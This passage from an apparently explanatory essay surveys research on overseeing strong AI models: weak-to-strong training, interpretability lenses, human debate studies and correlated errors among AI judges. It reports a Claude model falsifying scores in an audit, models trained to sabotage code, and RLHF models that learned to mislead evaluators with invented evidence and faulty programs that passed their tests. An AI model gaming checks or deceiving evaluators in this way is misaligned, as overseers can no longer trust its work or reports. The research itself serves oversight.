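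The difference matters when the weak teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. If the teacher always prefers longer replies, its labels will be easy to predict from the strong model's activations, and similar examples will share the same mistake. The first two signals would then favour these examples. A person could read a sample of the examples the method kept and a sample of those it rejected. She might discover what the method selects for, which she couldn't learn from the PGR or the formula.

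### Science without understanding

For now, people can understand and check the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues found that this took far less time than inventing the methods would have. In a follow-up study, Claude agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, and Anthropic reports that they mostly settled on published methods. For excessive agreement with users, 98% of the proposed methods relied on a single known technique.

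Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward research agents only for results, methods will later appear that people find hard to verify. They worry that at that point "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". Anthropic calls this possible outcome "alien science" and adds that the ideas might also be corrupted in ways that people would struggle to notice. Wen and colleagues suggest training the agents to make their work legible, as in prover-verifier games.

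The concern is especially serious for weak-to-strong training, because a good PGR can make up for not understanding the method only on tasks with known answers. On tasks that nobody can grade, developers would need to explain why the method should still work, which they can't do if nobody understands it.

### Learning when to trust the teacher

Both of the agents' methods read the strong model's activations, but *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the weak teacher's. Its trust function is a small neural network that takes the teacher's activations at the end of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers train this network on a dataset with known answers, then apply it to a new dataset without using the answers. They keep the labels with the highest scores and train the strong model on those.

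The table shows some of their results as percentage accuracy. In each case, the student trained on the same number of examples regardless of where its labels came from.

| Task | Weak teacher (accuracy) | Student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
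| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call the method "near-lossless" where its results are statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels. On general knowledge, this was true for five of the eight students, while one did significantly better than with correct labels and two did worse. The last row of the table shows that a large gap can remain.

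On general knowledge, the trust function itself adds little. The Qwen3-14B student's performance gap recovered (PGR), measured from the teacher's 52.6% to the ceiling, is about 100% with trusted labels and about 97% with random ones. Before any training, its PGR is already 78%. The trust function makes a bigger difference in chess.

Weak labels can beat correct ones partly because the trust function selects easier puzzles. When the researchers drew random puzzles of matching difficulty, smaller students made up part of the difference, but the 14B student scored only 35.9%, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the "mistakes" in the trusted labels were also good moves. A chess engine often rated them above the official answers, and replacing them with those answers lowered the 14B student's score slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the choice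 of puzzles. The researchers also found that the selected examples pull the student's parameters in more similar directions, which may make learning more stable.

Trust scores can support a statistical guarantee. If people check n of the labels that score above some threshold and find that a fraction r of them are wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate is no higher than

r + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

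If they check 1,000 labels and find 4% wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 7.9%. The engineer could explain this reason for trusting the labels to someone else without knowing how the trust function works. But the check requires a threshold fixed in advance, and it has the same limits as the bank's audit of a random sample.

The scores also became less reliable when the researchers moved a trust function from one format to another, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. And the method can't be applied directly to a human teacher, such as the bank's engineer, because she has no activations for a network to read. The researchers mention noisy human labels as future work, but a trust function for those would need other evidence, such as how long she took or how confident she felt.

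### From scores to concepts

A trust function or a probe used as a filter gives the engineer a number to act on, without reasons she could evaluate. Other interpretability methods try to name the concepts a model is using and test whether those concepts affect its output.

Anthropic researchers describe one such method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into words that people can read. It relies on measuring how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the final layer, from which the model chooses its next token. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in the text:

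J = average of (∂h_final ÷ ∂h_layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates their typical effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words that the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later. These are not necessarily the words it is about to write.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude reads code containing a bug that nobody has mentioned, the list includes "ERROR". In an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system but edited a file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared on the list as it wrote the false values. Another model, which researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, had "secretly" and "fraud" on its list even at the start of answers that looked ordinary.

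A word on the list might accompany a decision without contributing to it, so the researchers also altered the activations. They gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" partway through the processing. When they replaced only the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, then swapped its choice for a different item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

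The engineer could use this kind of test to check whether a stated reason is faithful. Suppose the model rejects the update and gives the skipped permission check as the reason, while the lens shows "permission" as the model processes the faulty routine and "malicious" as it processes the comments. She could suppress one direction at a time and see which change reverses the verdict. If only suppressing "malicious" reverses it, the model's explanation is unfaithful, even though the program does skip the permission check. An ordinary probe might show that the activations contain information about the permission check, but the model might not use that information.

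The lens covers only a small part of what happens inside a model, because the components it can label never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. It also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could show "permission" or "length" but not the whole thought that long names skip the check. People have to infer how the concepts connect, and they may get it wrong. When Claude falsified the scores, the word "realistic" also appeared. The researchers think this probably means Claude was trying to make the fake data look plausible, but the word alone does not establish that.

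The lens may also miss the processing behind one-word verdicts. When the researchers removed the most active nameable concepts throughout a text, Claude could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In a related test, they swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French". Claude then named a different author when asked for a famous writer in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A strong model trained on thousands of weak labels to answer "safe" or "unsafe" might learn to do so just as automatically, without relying on concepts that the lens can put into words. This is a guess, because the researchers studied Claude models rather than students trained on weak labels, but developers could test it by repeating the experiment on such a student.

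Training can also change what the lens shows. The researchers trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in the task. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens's list during tasks, and the model behaved dishonestly less often. When the researchers removed these concepts, most of the improvement disappeared, which suggests that the words reflected a real change. But if developers rewarded models for having reassuring words on the list, they would risk the problem that Kirchner and colleagues raised about written reasoning, and the lens might stop providing independent evidence.

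## What human judges and learners gained in experiments

An overseer may read a debate, or a list of the concepts active inside a model, and learn nothing from it. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they asked "will humans understand the debates" and admitted that only evidence could settle whether people are good enough judges, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Researchers have since run several experiments in which people, rather than small models, received a strong model's arguments or concepts. Most of these experiments measured how often people reached the correct verdict, which is the least of the five things the bank's engineer might have. One experiment, with chess grandmasters, came closer to measuring understanding.

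### Judges who had not read the story

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories, roughly 28,000 characters long, which only the debaters had read. Two debaters defended opposite answers, one of them correct, and could support their claims with short quotations marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

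Judges favoured the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies, where one person defended an answer that was wrong half the time. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued instead (78% with debate and 80% with consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of those cases, but in only about 60% when a human consultant defended a wrong answer.

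The researchers also measured how much each exchange told the judge:

Information gained = log₂(final probability of the correct answer ÷ initial probability)

A judge who moves from 50% to 95% confidence in an answer gains 0.93 bits if it is right and loses 3.32 if it is wrong. A judge who always finished at 95% would have to be right 78% of the time to break even. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round from human debates. They gained 0.00 from GPT-4's debates, although they picked the right answer 78% of the time.

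Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and found that model debaters clearly helped the judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model chose the most persuasive. The 21 judges, selected from 30 recruits, were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference.

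These results are now mainly of historical interest. The judges were at an unusual disadvantage because they lacked a text that they could easily have understood. People who had read the stories would probably have scored 89% or more, so debate nearly closed the gap, but it did so by passing on facts. A genuine quotation can settle a question about a story for any competent reader. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified quotations, because a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The bank's engineer already has all 400,000 lines of the update, but she lacks the time, and perhaps the ability, to follow them.

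Both teams looked into why judges went wrong. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the mistaken verdicts on human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 46% the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Neither team included correct verdicts in its error analysis, so neither analysis could be used to identify judges who were right for a bad reason.

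### People with opinions of their own

Overseers often have opinions about the matters they judge, unlike people judging questions about a story they have not read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore used claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 with sceptical ones from 650 candidates. Each person judged a claim true or false, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and judged the claim again.

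*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Every participant took part in only one exchange, so nobody could learn from one debate how to judge the next.

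The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after each exchange.

| Study | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Both groups | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | Single judges | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

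Rahman's team reports that debate had a 15.2-point advantage over consultancy among people with mainstream views. Only 6.9 points of this came from debate improving their answers. Another 7.5 came from consultancy making their answers worse, and the rest from a small difference at the start. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant argued against a judge who was already right. Judges kept the correct answer in only 49% of those 140 sessions.

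Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though it was still a poor guide to the right answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone with no information who always said 50% would score 0.25, slightly worse than judges did after debate but better than they did after consultancy.

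The improvement in the 2026 experiment is statistically significant. Judging from the percentages, 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. But the debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group, and its final lead of about 9 percentage points has a standard error of roughly 7.6, so the final scores do not clearly show that debate is better than consultancy. If developers used the verdicts after debate as weak labels, about two in five labels would be wrong.

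Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could use what they had learned on a related question. In one example, a judge reads a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The judge must then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who has learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed can work out the more plausible answer. Hills counts drawing such a conclusion as a sign of understanding, so the test could measure more than whether the judge reached the correct verdict.

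Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance, compared with 50.6% on the original questions before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit transferred, because people did about as well on the related questions as on the debated ones. But the plausible difference ranges from about 13 points worse on the related questions to 15 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a large loss. It is still unclear whether people can apply what they learn from a debate to related questions.

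In these two studies, the model judges' results did not reliably match those of the human judges. In the 2026 experiment, debate helped people, but among models it significantly improved one proprietary model's accuracy and lowered that of a small open one. In Rahman's experiment, models told to adopt the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves.

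### Convinced and mistaken

People can also become worse judges as a model learns to win their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to questions about stories, and ten students with programming experience judged programs. Unlike the judges in the debate studies, the first group were given the story, but they had three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people could read in that time. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

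Training made the models more convincing but barely changed their accuracy. Human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on the programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the story questions, depending on the reward model. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on the programs. On the story questions, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with a reward model trained on ordinary chat preferences, and from 42.9% to 58.5% with one trained on judgements of similar answers. With the latter reward model, people approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, often with high confidence.

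The trained models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The experiment's design partly caused this. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The models were also small (7 billion parameters), and the evaluators had little time. But people still made more mistakes when the reward was based on chat preferences, which was not designed to imitate these evaluators.

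The programming result is more troubling for combined schemes because the evaluators ran the code themselves and did not have to rely on the model's claims. The bank's engineer might test an update with three ordinary account names, see it work each time and approve it. Training a model on her approval gives it no incentive to fix a fault that appears only with a 65-character name, and the model may learn to leave exactly the faults that her tests miss. She would have checked her reason for approving the update, but the check would be too weak to support her verdict.

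Wen and colleagues found that a probe did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training. The same probe had been nearly perfect at detecting models deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger.

An opposing debater might protect people from this. A single model trained for approval is much like a consultant, and Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive arguments made model judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges, whose accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy when skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, although these differences may be due to chance. None of these teams trained debaters on human verdicts. However, the timed human checks in prover-verifier games show that training can make solutions easier to judge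 when the reward favours it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They assumed, as users of linear probes do, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves, so that the concepts were likely to be ones it had learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, which allowed the researchers to compare the line it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights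 *v* that satisfied this condition while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of a rejected line. The concept should be at least as strong at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one, or weaker if AlphaZero was trying to avoid it. Keeping the weights small removes irrelevant features. As printed, the condition allows every weight to be zero, so the method used in practice presumably requires some margin between the two lines.

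Many of the resulting concepts were familiar, or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should improve its choices more than training on random positions does. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
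- **Novelty.** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the concept's weights more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Under 2% of the original concepts passed both filters (0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017).

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new positions illustrating the same concepts, without AlphaZero's help. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and the number of positions.

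| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. The result is encouraging, but the gain is only 11 moves. The two sets of positions may have differed in difficulty, and practice alone may have taught the players to look for unusual moves. The researchers used random positions to control for general learning in the neural network, but they describe no similar control for the grandmasters.

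One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it invited the opponent to push a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the opposing king that justified giving up the queen in one continuation. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn was clever. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions for that concept, but found two in the four new ones. With another concept, a player matched AlphaZero's move in an early position but missed its move in a later one.

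### Why this is closer to understanding

The grandmasters had to use an idea in positions they had not seen, without a model's help. A debate judge, by contrast, can reach a correct verdict by trusting the more convincing debater and be no better prepared for the next question. The grandmasters were scored on how well they predicted AlphaZero's moves. Because AlphaZero plays better than they do, matching its moves more often should also make them better players. Their comments suggest that at least some of them understood why the moves worked.

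The players' scores could not show that they had learned the concept AlphaZero used. Schut and colleagues taught by example, without putting the concepts into words, so a player may have inferred a different idea that led to the same moves. The researchers did find that strengthening a concept's direction in AlphaZero improved its choices on positions illustrating known human strategies. That supports the method in general, but a similar test of the new concepts would be better evidence that the players had learned a reason AlphaZero actually used.

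Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually practical. A position fits on one board, and experts share a vocabulary for describing it. AlphaZero's record against strong opponents gives players good reason to take an odd move seriously, and its search supplies rejected alternatives to compare with each choice. A strong model that returns "unsafe" after reading the bank's update may not leave any alternatives to compare. If nobody can grade the update, a specialist who learns to agree with the model may only be learning its mistakes.

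The teachability filter creates a further difficulty for oversight. A teacher can drop the 98% of concepts that are hard to pass on or already known and still have something useful to teach, but an overseer needs to know about all the concepts behind a particular decision, including any that people cannot learn. The filter also tests whether another neural network can learn a concept, which may be a poor guide to what people can learn.

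### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how well people understand a strong model after a full combined scheme, though the literature is growing quickly and one may have been missed. The existing human experiments test parts of such schemes, and most of their scores could show only one of the engineer's five possible achievements.

| Study | What counted as success | What the score could detect |
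|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | The right answer about an unread story | A correct verdict |
| Rahman and colleagues | The right judgement of a disputed claim | A correct verdict |
| Carro and colleagues | The right statement about the debated question or a related one | A correct verdict, and some ability to draw conclusions from it |
| Wen and colleagues | The right judgement of a model's answer or program | A correct verdict |
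| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero's move in a new position | The ability to predict the model's decisions |

To fill the gap, researchers could ask people to predict a trained model's decisions on new cases, with and without help from the added method. Suppose they fine-tune a strong model on the verdicts of people who have read debates about programs. New participants then study 40 other programs and the model's verdict on each. One group sees only the verdicts, and another also reads debates about the programs. A third reads one-sided defences of the verdicts, equal in length to the debates, to test whether any extra text helps. The researchers then take the material away and ask everyone to predict the model's verdicts on a new set of programs.

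Simply counting correct predictions would be misleading. If the model judges 90 of 100 programs correctly, a participant who knows the right answers can predict 90 of its decisions without knowing anything about the model. She would predict none of its 10 mistakes. A better score gives equal weight to both:

Score = ½ × (share of the model's correct decisions predicted + share of its mistakes predicted)

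This participant would score 50%, the same as someone who guessed at random.

Some of the new programs should come in pairs that differ in one respect. In one version, researchers might repair the skipped permission check or delete the suspicious comments. Participants would say whether the change reverses the model's verdict. Researchers can score this question without knowing which verdict is right, so they could use it even for programs that nobody can grade. They could also ask participants to describe where the training method is likely to fail, then compare the descriptions with the model's later mistakes.

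Researchers could repeat the experiment with a strong model trained on labels from people who had not read debates, to see whether the added method makes the model itself more predictable. If each person made a single prediction, they would need about 360 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. They would need fewer people if each made many predictions.

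Debates could easily improve people's verdicts while leaving them unable to pass this test. The strong model never sees the transcripts, so a participant might learn from them to spot a missing permission check, then mispredict a model that reacts to comments. The grandmasters had an advantage because the lines they studied came from the same search that chose AlphaZero's moves.

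## Whether several imperfect checks add up

Leike's strongest argument for combining methods is that several together might expose a false answer, even if no single one shows people why a strong model made a decision. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he treats many alignment techniques as tests of whether a model's claims are consistent with something else. The table lists his examples, each with a hypothetical test on the bank's 400,000-line update.

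| The model's answer has to agree with | A test on the update |
|---|---|
| Its work on separate parts of the task | Give a fresh copy only the routine that handles account names and ask what it does |
| Its own explanations and critiques | Ask it to criticise its approval of the update |
| Its answers to the same question in other words | Ask one copy if the update is safe and another how a thief could exploit it |
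| Copies trained on human labels by weak-to-strong methods | Compare the verdicts |
| What people know about its inner workings | Look for concepts such as "fraud" while it writes its approval |
| Logic and probability | See if its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1 |
| Its own reading of the principles it should follow | Ask what those principles require when a reviewer finds a fault, then compare what it did |

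Leike argues that a model that passes many such tests is either telling the truth or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new test makes it harder for a model to lie successfully, so developers need only enough tests that even their best models can't do it.

Suppose the model is trying to hide the skipped permission check. A copy that sees only the routine for account names may not be able to tell that another copy has vouched for the whole update, so it has to work out for itself what to conceal. This makes lying harder, but copies of one model reason alike and might arrive at the same false account without communicating.

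Leike's two outcomes leave out a model that is wrong without being deceptive. If the model has wrongly learned that no account name can exceed 64 characters, its copies will probably agree, its probabilities can be consistent, and nothing inside it will suggest deceit. A test has to use information from outside the model to expose the mistake, for example by trying to open an account with a 65-character name.

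Passing the tests would give the bank's engineer a reason to trust the verdict, and according to computational reliabilism that reason might be sufficient. But she would not learn from the tests what was wrong with the program.

### Three checks that each miss a fifth of errors

How much trust the tests justify depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose the bank puts every program through three checks and blocks it if any of them raises an alarm. Each check misses 20% of unsafe programs. If the misses are independent, the share of unsafe programs that gets past all three is

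0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a type of fault that no current model recognises, defeats all three checks in 10% of cases. Each check still misses 20% overall, so its miss rate m in the remaining 90% of cases must satisfy

0.1 + 0.9m = 0.2, which gives m ≈ 0.111

If the misses in those remaining cases are independent, the joint miss rate is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101, or 10.1%

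The bank would let through more than twelve times as many unsafe programs as the first calculation suggests, even though each check is as accurate as before. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would only lower the share of unsafe programs that every check misses from 10.12% to 10.01%. A much worse check, one that missed half of all unsafe programs, would cut that share to about 5% if its misses were unrelated to the other checks' misses.

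*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the bank's checks wrongly flags 10% of safe programs, three independent checks together flag 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). If 10 of 1,000 programs are unsafe, the engineer would have to review about 278 flagged programs to find those 10. If she has too little time for that, she may start to dismiss alarms, and the low joint miss rate would no longer protect the bank.

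### Mistakes that models share

Most checks in combined schemes rely on language models, so it matters how often different models make the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA counts only agreement beyond that:

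CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then:

Chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)

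For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, their CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

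Models that grade other models also favour those similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this bias in all nine graders they tested, even after controlling for accuracy. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

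A panel of judges is therefore worth less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

Effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)φ] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

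All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little.

Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, and the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from a different but defensible reading of the question. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same measure, which suggests that people's mistakes overlap less than models' do.

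Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. That is higher than the correlation of 0.44 that the shared cause produces between any two checks in the bank's invented example.

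Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark. When the reference answer is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it and appear to err together. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and the judges' other errors were independent, judges with a measured error rate of 8% would still show a correlation of about 0.36. Because wrong reference answers make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors, they could also explain part of the trend with capability, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

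Hossain and colleagues added five small, weaker open models to a panel of six leading models acting as judges, which raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. More independent votes do not help if the added judges are too inaccurate and their votes count equally.

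### What a different teacher contributes

Goel and colleagues repeated weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The student gained more on tasks where its initial predictions differed more from its supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the difference in the two models' accuracy.

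This qualifies the elicitation hypothesis, that weak labels only draw out what the strong model already knows. To separate elicitation from knowledge supplied by the supervisor, the researchers compared the student with its supervisor and with a ceiling model trained on correct labels:

- Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student scored 71.9%. They attribute these successes to elicitation.
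- Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student scored 42.2%. They attribute these to the supervisor's complementary knowledge.

The second figure is probably too high as a measure of what the supervisor taught. Two copies of a strong model trained on different labels will not make exactly the same mistakes, so the student would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. Still, the results suggest that a supervisor can teach a student new things as well as draw out what it already knows. On average, the students reached 82.5% accuracy and the ceiling models 86.3%, but Goel and colleagues estimate that a student that made full use of its own knowledge and the supervisor's could reach 89.2%.

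The correlation between difference and gain is a reason to keep people among the supervisors, since their knowledge may differ from a model's more than another model's does. However, the experiment used only models and did not show that difference causes the gain.

### Confident mistakes where the teacher is unsure

A weak teacher is a poor check on its student if the student makes confident mistakes where the teacher cannot tell which answer is right. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Using pairs of chatbot replies, it scores each model from 0 to 1 on how strongly it favours the reply that people preferred. A student's mistake counts as "blind-spot deception" if the student's score is below 0.25 and the teacher's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper reports these cases as a share of all the student's mistakes.

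Teachers were trained by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and students by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the teacher's preferences.

| Teacher's training | Student's training | Blind-spot share, first dataset | Blind-spot share, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
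| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

"Deception" is a misleading name, because the measure doesn't show that a student intended to mislead anyone. But in one setting, nearly half of the student's mistakes were confident ones on which its teacher was unsure. Training the student with reinforcement learning produced higher shares of these mistakes than fine-tuning it with the same teacher, but which teacher was riskier depended on the dataset.

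Osooli and colleagues suggest using the spread of the student's scores as an early warning, because it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot share. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, since a student whose scores all lie near 0.5 will rarely score below 0.25, so a wider spread produces more confident mistakes. The researchers call the result exploratory because it rests on eight settings and one family of models.

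A combined scheme could use the teacher's uncertainty. The bank might hold a debate, or ask a person to look, whenever the student is confident and the teacher is not. This would catch blind-spot mistakes only if the extra check could recognise them, and it would also flag cases where the student was right to be more confident than its teacher. Osooli and colleagues do not report how many such cases there would be.

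### Different methods with the same weaknesses

Leike's tests differ from one another more than nine judges answering the same question do, so their errors may overlap less, though the evidence on this is thin. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models that grade work against a list of criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. Unstated grading conventions could explain some of this overlap.

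Dung and Mai approached the question by argument rather than experiment. They considered whether each of seven alignment techniques would fail under each of seven conditions. In their judgement, weak-to-strong training and reinforcement learning from AI feedback have the same weaknesses. Both could fail if:

- AI abilities advance in large jumps;
- models learn early to fake good behaviour;
- models collude;
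- narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other tasks;
- checking work is no easier than doing it;
- training for good behaviour generalises in dangerous ways.

They consider debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters concepts in a model's activations, a more promising pair. Debate might expose a model that fakes good behaviour. Representation engineering does not require work to be easier to check than to do, and it gives models no opportunity to collude. In their detailed analysis, they find both methods vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, but their summary omits this weakness for representation engineering.

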